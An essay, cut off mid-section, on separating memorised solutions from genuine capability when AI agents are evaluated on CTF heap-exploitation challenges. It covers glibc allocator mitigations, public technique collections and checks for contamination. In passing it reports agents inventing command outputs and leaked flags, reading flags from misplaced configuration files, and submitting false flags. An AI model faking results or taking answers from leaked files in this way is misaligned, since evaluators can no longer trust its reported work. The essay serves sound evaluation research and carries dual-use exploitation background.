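# Recall and New Construction in Tests of AI Heap Exploitation

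## Heap exploitation, and how much of it is already published

Heap exploitation is the use of a memory bug to take control of a running program through its heap, the region of memory where the program requests and releases blocks. People have published methods for it since at least 2001. Software vendors study it to learn how dangerous a bug is, and intruders use it to break into systems. It has also long been a standard category of puzzle in capture-the-flag contests (CTFs), where players attack a deliberately flawed program to recover a secret string. More recently, AI developers and independent evaluators have begun giving the same puzzles to AI systems to test how well they can attack software.

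That use has a drawback, because the puzzles and the methods for solving them are public. Often a complete working solution is public too, sometimes with the secret string printed at the end. AI models have probably trained on much of this material. An AI system that solves such a puzzle may have worked out the answer or remembered it, and the result alone is the same either way. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of what a heap attack consists of, and in particular of why a solution that works against one version of a system library fails against the next.

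### The heap and the allocator

A C program often needs memory whose size nobody knew when the programmer wrote it, for instance to hold a message that a user is about to type. It calls a function named malloc with a size and gets back the address of a block at least that large. When it has finished with the block, it passes the address to a second function, free. The code behind these two functions is the allocator. On most Linux systems the allocator belongs to glibc, the GNU C Library, which almost every program on the machine loads. (Academic papers tend to call glibc's allocator ptmalloc, after the older project from which it grew.)

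An allocator should be fast and waste little memory, but these aims conflict. Yun, Kapil and Kim (2019), in *Automatic Techniques to Systematically Discover New Heap Exploitation Primitives*, compared widely used allocators and found that they balance the two in similar ways. The allocators sort blocks by size, so that a request for 40 bytes never has to search through thousand-byte blocks. They store their records, mainly sizes and addresses, unencoded. Many also keep these records next to the user's data or, once the program has freed a block, inside that block, since the space is no longer in use.

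The records inside released blocks link them into free lists. Each released block holds the address of the next one in its list, so the allocator only has to store the address of the first. glibc keeps many of these lists. Yun and colleagues counted 62 for small blocks, 63 for large ones, one "unsorted" list where released blocks wait for sorting, ten "fast bins" for very small blocks and, since version 2.26, another 64 in a cache private to each thread (a thread is one of several strands of work that a program runs side by side). Many attack techniques are named after these lists, which is why "fastbin" and "tcache", short for the per-thread cache, appear throughout the literature.

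The allocator's records and the program's data share the same memory, so a program that writes where it should not may overwrite records that the allocator later acts on.

### From a bug to a primitive

Most heap challenges involve one of three bugs. In an overflow, the program writes more data into a block than the block can hold, and the excess overwrites whatever is next to it. In a use-after-free, the program frees a block but keeps using its address, so it reads or changes memory that now contains the allocator's records or that the allocator has given to another part of the program. In a double free, the program frees the same block twice. The block can then appear twice in the free lists, and the allocator may later give it to two parts of the program that each treat it as their own.

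On its own, a bug of this sort mostly causes a crash. An attacker wants to turn it into a primitive, a reusable ability such as reading or writing memory at an address of the attacker's choosing. Lecture slides from KAIST, a South Korean university, show this step from vulnerability to exploitation primitive, with an overflow that yields two overlapping blocks as one example. The initial bug can be tiny. Yun and colleagues mention a case in which one stray zero byte in the allocator's records was enough to gain higher privileges on Chrome OS.

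An attacker with a primitive still has to use it to take over the target program, despite mitigations, the built-in defences that make bugs harder to exploit. The most common mitigation, address space layout randomisation, places a program's memory regions at unpredictable addresses on each run. The ability to write anywhere is of little use to an attacker who does not know where anything is, so many heap attacks also need a leak, which is a way to make the program reveal one of its own addresses.

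Turning a bug into a primitive depends mostly on the allocator and very little on the particular program. Yun and colleagues write that attackers like heap bugs partly because the exploitation techniques "tend to be application-independent", so a person can write attack code without deep knowledge of the application. This also makes the techniques worth publishing and memorising. Someone who has learned one from an old puzzle can use it on a program that nobody has written about, and the same presumably holds for a language model.

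### Why a solution depends on the glibc version

A technique that corrupts the allocator's records depends on how the allocator lays out those records, the order in which it searches its lists, and the checks it makes before using them. All of these change between releases. Yun and colleagues listed 21 integrity checks in glibc's allocator with the version in which each first appeared, from 2.0.1 to 2.27. These checks abort the program when a record looks wrong, for example when two neighbours in a list do not point to each other.

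That check blocked the first famous technique. "Vudo Malloc Tricks", a 2001 article in the hacker magazine *Phrack*, described how an attacker could exploit the allocator as it removes a block from a doubly linked list, where each block points both forwards and backwards. According to *Safe-Linking* (Itkin, 2020), glibc 2.3.6 closed the gap in 2005 by checking both neighbours before removing a block. Yun and colleagues date the check to 2.3.4, which is a reason to look up exact version boundaries in glibc's source history. After the check was added, attackers moved to the singly linked lists, which had no such protection.

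Some changes have helped attackers. In August 2017, glibc 2.26 turned on the per-thread cache by default because it made programs faster. The new cache skipped the checks that the older lists made, and Yun and colleagues wrote that this made the existing defences ineffective against past techniques. The maintainers later fixed some of this. A simple double free into the cache worked from 2.26 to 2.28, until a patch blocked it, and somebody then published a way around the patch called House of Botcake.

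Safe-linking arrived in 2.32, in August 2020, and finally protected the singly linked lists. Itkin, who designed it at the security company Check Point, had the allocator disguise each list address before storing it. If $P$ is the address to store and $L$ is the place in memory that will hold it, the allocator writes

$$P \oplus (L \gg 12)$$

where $\oplus$ combines two numbers bit by bit and $\gg 12$ drops the lowest twelve bits of $L$ (the shift for the usual memory page of 4,096 bytes). The remaining low bits of $L$ come from address randomisation, so an attacker who has not learned a heap address cannot compute a value that decodes to the intended target. A second test backs this up. On 64-bit systems every block begins at a multiple of 16, so the allocator can reject any decoded address that does not, and a blind attempt fails 15 times out of 16. Itkin was frank that this was no "magic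 bullet". In practice it added a requirement: attacks on these lists that used to work without a leak now need one.

A year later the maintainers removed the malloc hooks, a common target for attackers' writes. These were variables in which a programmer could store the address of a function for glibc's allocator to call at each request or release, mainly for debugging, but anyone with a write primitive could store an address there too. Red Hat (2021), whose engineers work on glibc, called the hooks "an easy exploit primitive in practically every program that ran on Linux distributions" and noted that a trivial web search found a long list of attacks that relied on them. Version 2.32 deprecated the hooks and 2.34 removed them in August 2021. According to glibc's change note, *Remove malloc hooks*, compatibility symbols remain for older programs but the hooks no longer have any effect. An old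 solution script can therefore run almost to its end on a newer system and still fail.

The changes have not slowed down. According to the GNU C Library's release notes, version 2.42 allowed the per-thread cache to hold large blocks as well, if an administrator enables this. The maintainers then removed the fast bins, which some of the oldest techniques still in use rely on. A developer had tried this by September 2017 and reported in the glibc mailing list's *Avoid atomics in have_fastchunks* (2017) that the allocator ran faster with both the fast bins and the new cache than with either alone. By 22 December 2025 the code was gone. Fedora's *glibc-2.42.9000-17.fc44* (2025), an update that tracked the development version, includes several changes that remove fast bins and one that sets the default capacity of each per-thread list to 16 blocks. The capacity had been seven for years, and many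 published scripts hard-code that number.

Neither change is in the news list of *The GNU C Library version 2.43 is now available* (Huettel, 2026), the 23 January 2026 announcement of the first release to contain them. Someone who chose a glibc version for a test from the release notes alone would not have learned that a whole family of techniques had stopped working. Version 2.44 followed on 25 July 2026. Its announcement, which Coopersmith (2026) forwarded to a security mailing list as *The GNU C Library version 2.44 is now available, fixes 3 CVEs*, includes a warning that future versions may relax the alignment of small blocks. If that happens, the maintainers will presumably have to revisit the alignment test in safe-linking.

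For these reasons, the organisers of a heap challenge normally fix the glibc version and often supply the library file with the program. The same program with the same bug may need a different solution under a different glibc version.

### The public record

Yun and colleagues compiled a timeline of publications that introduced new heap techniques, counting 28 techniques in thirteen publications between 2001 and 2016. The true number is surely higher, because the table omits "The Malloc Maleficarum", the 2005 mailing-list post that started the custom of naming techniques "House of" something, and stops in 2018, before safe-linking prompted a new round of techniques.

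The last entry in the timeline is the paper's own work, a program called ArcHeap that discovered five unpublished techniques against glibc. ArcHeap started with a model of how allocators are generally built, a set of common bug types and a set of things an attacker might be able to do. It then tried random combinations and checked whether any of them produced a primitive. An earlier tool, HeapHopper, which explores program paths symbolically, found none of the five. Without technique-specific hints, HeapHopper rediscovered three of eight known techniques and ArcHeap rediscovered all eight. So years before AI agents were any good at security work, a program could find new heap techniques without being given descriptions of them. ArcHeap had an easier task than a CTF player, though, because it produced short demonstrations against the allocator itself and never had to find a bug in an application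 or get past that application's defences.

For anyone learning the subject today the usual starting point is how2heap, a public code repository that Shellphish, a CTF team from the University of California, Santa Barbara, started. It holds one short C program per technique, written to be read and stepped through, and separate versions of a program where a new glibc release forced an adjustment. The front page has a table of 37 files. For most of the techniques it gives the range of glibc versions on which the technique works, and for many it also has a link to the patch that stopped it or the names of CTF challenges that a player can solve with it. A few rows give the flavour:

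| Technique | Works on glibc | Challenges listed |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe unlink | up to the latest | HITCON 2014 *stkof*, Insomni'hack 2017 *Wheel of Robots* |
| Fastbin dup into stack | before 2.43 | 9447 *search-engine*, 0CTF 2017 *babyheap* |
| House of Force | before 2.29 | Boston Key Party 2016 *cookbook*, BCTF 2016 *bcloud* |
| House of Orange | before 2.26 | HITCON 2016 *houseoforange* |
| House of Tangerine | 2.26 and later | picoCTF 2024 *high frequency troubles* |

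The last column matters most for testing, because a model that trained on this table and is then given a program called *bcloud* may be able to name a technique that solves it without opening the file. The middle column also matters, because a model can learn from it which methods to rule out on a given version, and ruling them out saves a human player a good deal of time.

"Unsafe unlink" in the first row descends from the 2001 technique, adapted to pass the checks added over two decades. Professionals also consult the collection. In Red Hat's engineering ticket *Harden malloc against "unsafe unlink" heap exploits*, glibc developers point to how2heap's version of the attack for glibc 2.41 while considering whether to disguise the addresses in doubly linked lists too. Copies of the collection also appear elsewhere on the web. For example, ecosyste.ms' directory entry for the project, *Educational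 Heap Exploitation*, reproduces the front page with its table, so a model's training data could include the same text from several sites.

After a contest, players also customarily publish writeups of how they solved particular challenges. A good writeup includes the reasoning, the working script and often the flag, the secret string that proves the challenge was solved. CTFtime, which keeps the international contest calendar and team rankings, also has pages for individual challenges where players post or link their writeups, so anyone who knows a challenge's name can usually find its solutions in a minute. Some people collect writeups by subject. *Shogun*, for example, is a repository of writeups for glibc heap challenges, organised as a course with chapters on the free lists, malloc's source code and useful primitives. *Shogun* is based on glibc 2.38 and notes that a new version comes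 out roughly every six months.

This literature is uneven, which affects how to interpret a test. Well-known older contests have dozens of writeups in several languages, while a challenge from a small regional contest may have one or none. Less has been published on newer glibc versions than on 2.23 or 2.31, which many contests used because they were the defaults in popular Ubuntu releases. The writeups range from general methods that apply to many programs to exploit scripts that need only the right server address.

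### Agents, benchmarks and training data

An AI agent here is a language model connected to software that runs commands. The model receives a description of the task and writes a command, such as one that disassembles a program. The software runs the command and adds the output to the text the model sees. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on time, money or steps. For heap challenges, the agent usually has a Linux machine with a debugger and the scripting tools that human players use.

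A CTF benchmark is a collection of challenges packaged for agents to attempt automatically. Each comes with its files, often a small server to attack, and the correct flag, a string that a script compares with the agent's submission. The score is the share of challenges solved. This method is easy to run and hard to dispute, since an agent cannot guess a long random string. But a correct submission shows only that the agent obtained the flag, not how. If the benchmark kept the flag from the original contest, a published writeup may contain it.

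Public web pages reach training data through crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page and save copies of what they find. The non-profit Common Crawl publishes such copies in bulk, and AI developers run their own crawlers. The developers filter the text for quality, remove many duplicates and train on what remains. Dataset builders also copy whole public code repositories from hosting sites such as GitHub. A repository like how2heap could therefore enter training data as a web page, as source files, and again through a forked copy.

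Outsiders can rarely confirm that a given page was in a model's training data, because developers seldom publish full lists of their sources. Developers do often publish a training cutoff, the date after which no new text entered the training data. A writeup from before the cutoff may be in the data, and one from after it should not be. However, some developers state the cutoff only to the month, and a model may go through further training on newer material after the main run. The cutoff also doesn't prevent look-up, where an agent with internet access fetches a writeup during the test.

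### An example: the notekeeper challenge

Suppose a mid-sized contest in the spring of 2021 included a heap challenge called *notekeeper*. The program is invented, but hundreds of real ones resemble it. Its menu lets the user create, edit, display and delete notes. Deleting a note frees the block that held its text, but the program keeps the old address and will still edit or display the deleted note, which is a use-after-free. The organisers built the program against glibc 2.31, which has the per-thread cache and the malloc hooks but not safe-linking. A week after the contest, one of the teams posted a writeup and linked to it on CTFtime. The writeup explains the bug, names a technique from how2heap, and gives the full script and the flag.

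Four years later, an evaluator puts *notekeeper* into a benchmark. The agent under test uses a model with a 2025 training cutoff. It receives the program, the library file and a server address, and submits the correct flag after forty minutes.

The result shows that the agent can operate the tools, keep a long task on track and, unless it merely submitted the flag from the writeup, get a delicate script to work against a live server, which many human beginners fail to do. It doesn't show where the solution came from. The model may have reproduced the script from memory, or remembered the outline of this writeup and filled in the rest. It may never have seen *notekeeper* in training but recognised it as a textbook case for a known technique. Or it may have studied the program and the allocator and found its own route. An evaluator who wants to predict how the agent would do against unfamiliar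 software needs to know which of these happened, but the score is the same in every case.

An evaluator can rebuild *notekeeper* against a current glibc, which leaves the bug in place but breaks the published solution. The script in the writeup ends by overwriting a malloc hook, and glibc stopped calling those hooks in version 2.34.

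## What counts as recall, and which kinds matter

How much it matters that an agent may have remembered *notekeeper* depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude from the score. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, took this view in a late 2025 post about cheating in its own evaluations. It counted a solution as spoiling a measurement when the solution departed from what the evaluator intended to measure, whether or not the model had broken an explicit rule or understood that it was cheating. Its reason was that such a result may not carry over outside the test. So an evaluator has to decide what claim the score should support before judging any run, and ideally before choosing the challenges.

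Evaluators of heap exploitation mostly want either to estimate present misuse risk or to forecast how a model will do against software it has no record of. Present misuse risk means what someone with access to the model could do now to software that people run.

The choice of what to count can change a headline number a good deal. ExploitGym is a benchmark of 898 real bugs, all since patched, in which the agent is given a bug and must use it to run code it shouldn't be able to run and fetch a flag. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from their employer Anthropic, captured 226 flags within two hours per task, but only 157 of them through the bug that the test supplied. Someone estimating misuse risk would count all 226, because an attacker can use any bug that works, while someone asking whether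 the model can turn a given bug into an attack would count 157. Recall raises the same problem, but with more than two cases to tell apart.

### Four ways to the same flag

**Answer recall** is remembering the flag or the exact script that solves the challenge. An agent doing this on *notekeeper* might submit the flag without connecting to the server, or write the whole script as its first command.

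Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, a survey of automated penetration testing (authorised, simulated break-ins), recount a finding from an agent project called EnIGMA. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote an entire session in a single reply, inventing the outputs of its own commands, and in some cases the invented session included a real flag. It invented outputs in 38.4% of runs on InterCode-CTF, an older benchmark, with a solution leakage rate of 14.1%. The survey describes the behaviour as unreliable and says it looks more like a fallback when a task is too hard.

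Answer recall is the easiest kind to catch, because either the flag appears in the agent's text before it appears in any output, or the script contains numbers the agent never measured, such as an offset in the library file. Changing the flag on the server makes a memorised flag useless, but a memorised script will still print the new one.

**Solution recall** is remembering the steps that solve one particular challenge. The agent writes its own script, measures its own addresses and fixes its own mistakes, so the log looks like honest work. But it may go straight to the delete function before reading the rest of the program, create notes of the same sizes and in the same order as the 2021 writeup, and plan from the start to overwrite a malloc hook. The main sign of recall is that the agent acts on information it has not yet found. It may also keep to its plan despite evidence against it,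 for example by still aiming for the hook after the evaluator has moved the program to a glibc version that ignores hooks. This second sign is ambiguous, though, because many general heap tutorials also end at a malloc hook.

**Technique recall** is remembering a general published method and applying it to an unfamiliar target. Here the model knows nothing about *notekeeper*. The agent reads the program, notices that it can still edit deleted notes, checks the glibc version, and recognises a situation that how2heap covers. It then fits the method to the program by finding out which menu options request memory, what sizes they allow and where a leak might come from. The agent reaches its diagnosis after reading the program, and it often names the technique. It should also be able to solve a different program with the same bug and no writeup. A competent CTF player works in roughly this way,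 and Lee and Brumley (2026) report in *ExploitBench* that agents did the same when attacking V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome.

**Construction** means working out a method for obtaining a primitive when no remembered solution supplies one. An evaluator can't test for this with the original *notekeeper*, because a textbook method works on it and an agent has no reason to look further. The evaluator would need a version in which the published methods fail, perhaps because the menu refuses the allocation sizes they rely on. If the agent constructs a method, the run record should contain guesses about the allocator, experiments that test them, several failures, and finally a method that a literature search doesn't find.

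A search for earlier examples can never prove that a technique is new. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026), security researcher Sean Heelan gave agents a previously unreported bug in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. In the hardest setting, GPT-5.2 got past the defences by chaining seven function calls through the code that glibc runs when a program exits. Heelan wrote that he had not seen the approach before and could find no written example, but would not be surprised if capture-the-flag (CTF) players and professionals already knew it.

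Better evidence comes from an expert who knows a target well enough to say what is public. Cheng and colleagues quote Seunghyun Lee, co-author of ExploitBench, on a 2023 V8 bug whose public exploits worked only some of the time. Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Lee and the author of the original exploit had privately discussed the same plan and dismissed it as too complex. Lee knew of no public information on the technique. This is about the best evidence of construction available now, but it is one case, picked because it was impressive, and the model's developer publicised it.

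A single run can mix all of these. No exploit existed for the QuickJS bug, so Heelan's agents had to work out how to use it to read and change memory, but they got past the mitigations through gaps that exploit writers already knew. It therefore makes more sense to classify each step of a run than the run as a whole. On *notekeeper*, the steps would be the leak, the write and the takeover of the program, and an agent might remember how to do two of them and invent the third.

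### Contamination and look-up

Everything so far concerns what a model learned in training. An agent can also obtain a solution during the test. CAISI separates the two but gives them similar names. "Training data contamination" means benchmark material in the training data, which is called simply "contamination" here. "Solution contamination" means that an agent gets information during the test that reveals the solution and would not be available in the situation the test imitates. The most common form is look-up. Another is files left in the test environment by mistake, and CAISI once found that agents had read a flag from a configuration file.

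Looking up a solution and remembering one have different causes, so a precaution against one does little about the other. Cutting off the internet stops an agent from fetching a *notekeeper* writeup but doesn't affect what the model remembers of it. Choosing challenges released after the training cutoff addresses memory but doesn't prevent look-up. The run record shows the command that fetched a page, but it has no comparable sign of when a model remembers something.

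Look-up can raise scores a lot. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) cites an experiment from the CTFusion project in which web search raised an agent's score from 12.59% to 24.07%. Several of the submitted flags came from public solutions. Some of the gain may also have come from documentation and general tutorials, which human players read during contests too.

The four-way classification also helps distinguish reading a tutorial from reading the answer. An agent that opens how2heap during the test has looked up a technique, while one that opens the *notekeeper* writeup has looked up a solution and possibly the flag. Under CAISI's definition, the evaluator has to ask which of these pages an attacker would have in the situation the test imitates. Any attacker can read how2heap, but nobody has posted a walkthrough for a particular hospital's internal software.

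### Is technique recall a capability?

Hardly anyone would call remembering a flag a sign of skill. People disagree about technique recall, and the disagreement has practical consequences because most of what current agents do on heap challenges is probably technique recall.

One argument for counting technique recall is that people rely on it too. Heelan points out that human exploit developers, like his agents, usually use known gaps in a mitigation rather than inventing a new way through it for each exploit. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* treats this knowledge as the main asset. It argues that all exploit development builds on a library of documented bug classes and tricks, including ways of arranging an allocator's blocks, and that models already have the whole library in their weights. The remaining work is matching patterns and searching for a path that satisfies the constraints,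 which the essay considers the sort of problem models are best at. On this view, subtracting technique recall from a score would penalize a model for knowledge the work requires.

One can accept all of that and still object that a score on published challenges tells you little about targets where no published method fits. Heelan makes this objection too, writing that tests based on CTFs or old vulnerabilities "just aren't that informative" about finding and exploiting unknown bugs in hard targets. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that they turned to zero-days, which are previously unknown bugs, because with known vulnerabilities it can be hard to tell a new capability from a remembered solution. The CTFusion project found that agents solved 14.4% of a reused benchmark but only 6.3% of the challenges in live contests,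 though the live contests may have been harder.

Zero-days don't settle the dispute over techniques, however, because a model can find a new bug and exploit it with an old technique. Carlini and colleagues are right that a model can't have memorised a bug nobody had found, but that rules out only answer recall and solution recall.

I think the two sides are mostly answering different questions. The one real disagreement they could have is over how much unseen software can be exploited with published methods, and for glibc that depends on the version. The comparison with human experts also assumes that a model which knows a technique can use it.

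### Knowing a technique and applying it

In *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with CTFKnow, a set of 3,992 questions. They scraped more than 10,000 writeups from CTFtime and kept 1,084 that were detailed, described the challenge and didn't rely on images or outside links. GPT-4 extracted up to two pieces of knowledge from each, and a DeepSeek model discarded whatever didn't match the source. They turned each of the remaining 1,996 items into two questions that describe the same situation. The single-choice question lists possible methods, one of them correct, and the open-ended question asks what to do. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 323 items by hand and found slight errors in two.

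The results below are percentages of correct answers. The memory-corruption columns cover the 459 items in the category that includes heap challenges.

| | Single-choice, all | Open-ended, all | Single-choice, memory corruption | Open-ended, memory corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 50.7 | 88.0 | 48.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.9 | 51.9 | 85.4 | 50.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 86.5 | 36.8 | 86.1 | 32.0 |
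| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.2 | 35.4 | 79.1 | 32.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 79.2 | 30.4 | 78.0 | 26.4 |
| Five student CTF players (sample) | 63.3 | 32.7 | 66.7 | 36 |

Every model recognised far more methods than it could produce. Llama 3 scored within two points of GPT-4o when the right answer was shown and about fourteen points behind when it wasn't, so a quiz on heap techniques could have ranked the two as equals.

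Some of the gap comes from the format. Multiple-choice options allow guessing and elimination, and the students' scores also fell by about half without them. The marking was also strict. Another model compared each open-ended answer with one reference answer and accepted it only if it would have the same effect without changes.

Ji and colleagues read logs from earlier benchmarks and found agents that had identified the right approach but failed to capture the flag because a software library was missing or because they couldn't debug their own script. To address both problems, they built an agent that could retrieve CTFKnow's entries as it worked and had better interactive tools. It solved 73 of InterCode-CTF's 100 challenges, against 59 without the retrieval and 61 without the tools. Both additions seem to have helped, but if the retrieved entries included writeups of the same challenges,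 some of the gain came from looking up solutions.

The newest model CTFKnow tested is a GPT-4o version from August 2024, so the paper's percentages are not a good guide to current systems. By May 2026, Lee and Brumley had Mythos Preview running code of its choosing on 18 of 41 known V8 bugs, which takes much more than naming a method. The gap between knowing a technique and using it seems to persist in weaker systems. In tests that Peng and colleagues ran mostly with DeepSeek's v3.2 model, about 57% of attempts on a known vulnerability identified it correctly but failed to build a working attack, though the task was general penetration testing, not a heap challenge. CTFKnow's design remains useful because it measures whether a model knows a technique separately from whether it can use it. A solved challenge is evidence that the model can use a technique, even when it recalled the technique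 from memory.

### What to discount for each purpose

The two purposes call for different treatment:

| How the agent got the flag | Estimating present misuse risk | Forecasting results on unseen software |
|---|---|---|
| Look-up of the flag or of this challenge's solution | Discount, unless attackers would have the same page | Discount |
| Answer recall | Discount | Discount |
| Solution recall | Discount for contest puzzles, count in part for bugs in software still in use | Discount |
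| Technique recall | Count | Count only where published methods still work |
| Construction | Count | Count |

Solution recall is hard to assess as a misuse risk. No company runs *notekeeper*, so remembering how to break it doesn't help an attacker. Remembering an exploit for a real bug can help, because many machines go unpatched for years. But that exploit was already public, so the model adds only the skill of adapting it to a particular machine and getting it to run. An evaluator should try to measure that skill and not count the exploit itself.

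A misuse estimate should count technique recall in full, because an attacker who uses the model also gets what it has memorized. Heelan is "almost certain" that agents built on Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 could produce working exploits for the firmware of a huge number of routers and cameras in under a week of work, though he hadn't tried it. If he is right, the agents would hardly need to invent anything, but that wouldn't make the owners of those devices any safer.

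The value of a remembered technique for forecasting depends on the target's allocator. A model that solves ten challenges with fast-bin methods on glibc 2.31 has shown that it can carry out a delicate attack, and that skill should transfer. The methods themselves stopped working in 2.43. If the forecast concerns programs that will run on 2.43 or later, those ten successes are little evidence of whether the model would find a different method, and the evaluator needs results from targets where the model had to find one.

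## Checking how exposed each target is before the test

To judge whether a model had to find a method itself, an evaluator needs to know what the model could have remembered. That depends on both the target and the model. For example, *notekeeper* would be a fair test for a model trained in 2020 but a poor one for a model trained in 2025. So before any agent runs, the evaluator should write an exposure record, which lists what was public about each target and when.

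### The exposure record

| Entry | What to write down | For *notekeeper* |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Contest, year, name, and a hash (a fingerprint computed from the program file) | The spring 2021 contest and the file's hash |
| First public date | The day the organisers released it or, for a real bug, the day the fix appeared | Spring 2021 |
| Solutions | Every writeup and script, with its date and whether it prints the flag | One writeup a week later, with script and flag |
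| Copies | Archives, benchmarks and published agent runs that include it | One benchmark |
| Method | Technique, glibc version, and whether how2heap lists the challenge | Use-after-free on 2.31, a how2heap technique |
| Flag | Original or replaced | Original |
| Model | Exact version, stated cutoff, release date, date of the test | Cutoff in 2025 |

The hash is included because challenge names repeat. One archive of old challenges has a *babyheap* from the 2017 0CTF contest, another from 2019, and a *babyheap2018* in between. A search by name alone would mix up their writeups.

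The search for solutions starts at the challenge's CTFtime page, then moves to search engines, code hosting sites and players' blogs, in more than one language. Finding nothing is weak evidence that no solution exists. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 8,361 CTFtime writeups with 658 old challenges by approximate name and found at least one writeup for 150 of the challenges (23%). The share with a published solution is probably higher, because many players post only on their own sites.

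Copies of a challenge are easy to overlook. CTF-Dojo repackages challenges from an archive run by pwn.college, a teaching project at Arizona State University, so each of its challenges is in at least two collections. Published agent runs also expose a challenge, because a later model could train on a successful attempt even if no human ever wrote the challenge up. Stanford AIMS's *NYU CTF Bench* page lists results for each challenge from 15 leaderboard submissions, which came with run records.

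Names can also reveal the method. Korda and Evron (2026), in *OpenAnt*, point out that the Juliet Test Suite, a standard collection of over 80,000 flawed code samples, puts the type of bug in the file names. Heap challenges do this too, and a player who sees *babytcache* knows which list to attack.

### Why a training cutoff is weak evidence

The record's last row suggests a simple rule of trusting any target released after the model's training cutoff. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a test built from new biomedical papers, lists the cutoffs that developers published for eight current models. They range from September 2025 for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B to June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI gave exact dates, 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra and 18 May for GPT-6 Luna. The entries for the other six models give only a month.

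The bigger problem is that the stated cutoff may cover only pre-training, when the model learns from a huge body of text, and not post-training, which shapes it for particular uses. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026), which tested a model on a physics olympiad held after its cutoff, treats the cutoff as a by-product of preparing the pre-training data. A developer can add newer material in post-training without contradicting the stated date. On this account, a test risks contamination if it came out before the model did, even if it came out after the cutoff.

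The release date is therefore safer to use than the cutoff, provided it is for the exact version under test. A developer can also update a hosted model with new data without announcing it or changing the model's name, and outsiders would have no way to tell, so the record should include the version identifier and the date of the test.

Post-training may also include security puzzles. Zhuo and colleagues built CTF-Dojo for this purpose. Two models attempted the challenges, and the team kept 486 successful runs on 274 of them, then trained versions of the open model Qwen3 on those runs. The largest version's average score on three CTF benchmarks rose from 20.3% to 31.9%. The 2017 *babyheap* is among the 274, so testing one of these models on it would mean testing on training data, whatever the pre-training cutoff. Zhuo and colleagues removed three challenges that overlapped with their test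 benchmarks. They published the full list, so anyone can check whether a target is on it, but a developer that trains on private collections provides no such list.

The first public trace of a real bug is often its patch. A patch shows which lines were wrong, and programmers often add a test containing an input that triggers the bug. Both may be online well before an advisory is published. *PentestEval* (2025), a penetration-testing benchmark, sorted its vulnerabilities by the date they entered the public CVE catalogue, and grouped 83 undisclosed or uncatalogued ones with those disclosed after the cutoff. That is a reasonable first pass, but some vulnerabilities in that group may have been public before the cutoff. *BioStudyBench* is stricter. It dates every paper by its earliest appearance anywhere, which excluded 95 candidates.

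Telling the model to ignore what it knows is no substitute for checking each target's exposure. *BioStudyBench* rejects that option, citing earlier work in which models kept using later knowledge despite such instructions.

### Asking for the answer by name

The easiest check doesn't require the target itself. The evaluator turns off web access and tools, gives the model a challenge's contest, year and name, and asks for the flag. In a second question, the evaluator asks where the bug is, which technique applies and which block sizes the solution script requests. The evaluator repeats both questions many times, since answers vary, and also asks about invented challenges with plausible names to see how often the model makes up a confident answer.

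There seem to be no published results for this check on CTF flags, but the value of a correct answer is clear in one case. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that most claims about what a model trained on come without a false-positive rate that anyone can calculate. Random strings are an exception, because a model that never saw one can only guess. If a flag contains $n$ random characters from an alphabet of $a$, the chance that $k$ guesses include it is at most

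$$\frac{k}{a^n}$$

With eight random hexadecimal digits and 100 guesses, the chance of hitting the flag is about one in 43 million. But many flags are phrases, often puns on the technique, and a model might guess one from the challenge's name.

If a model gives the correct random flag and the prompt didn't leak it, the model saw the flag in training and can still retrieve it. This doesn't show whether an agent would use the flag during a run. A model that names House of Force for *bcloud* may know the pairing only from how2heap's table. There is better evidence that it recalls the solution if it also gives the faulty function, the block sizes and the order of menu choices, since nobody can work them out from a name.

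Failure to answer shows much less. The model may recall the solution only after seeing something closer to the writeup, such as the program's menu or a disassembled function. It may also refuse whether or not it remembers the solution, because many developers train their models to turn down requests for attack code.

### Flags from agents that never touch the target

This kind of recall can also appear by accident in an ordinary run. On InterCode-CTF, Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented whole sessions without sending a command to the target, which the EnIGMA team calls soliloquizing. Peng and colleagues suggest that the leaked solutions may be related to the benchmark's age, which gave its contents more time to reach training data. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) adds that the problem cannot be detected from solve rates.

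An evaluator can turn this accident into a check by running the agent a few times with its usual tools and the challenge description but no program file or server. The original flag can then come only from memory or from a leak in the test environment. Wrong flags don't count. Peng and colleagues found that 8 of 13 agent systems produced false flags on at least one challenge, for instance by mistaking encoded text for a flag, and switching to Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 did not fix this. A run that ends without the flag is again weak evidence that the model hasn't seen the challenge, since the missing files might have prompted recall.

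### Completing a truncated writeup

The next check gives the model more information by supplying the start of a text and asking it to continue. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) illustrates it with a school maths question containing the words "Jerica is twice Louis' age." If a model given only "Jerica is" continues with exactly the rest, it very likely trained on the question. For *notekeeper*, the evaluator would paste in the writeup up to just before a specific detail, such as the sizes of the notes, and ask the model to continue word for word.

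*VEX-BENCH* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) provides a good template. In each of the benchmark's 75 cases, an agent must decide whether a known flaw in a third-party component affects a software project. The cases come from public pull requests (proposed code changes with discussion attached), so a model might have read them in training. The paper's leakage check, in Appendix C, has two parts.

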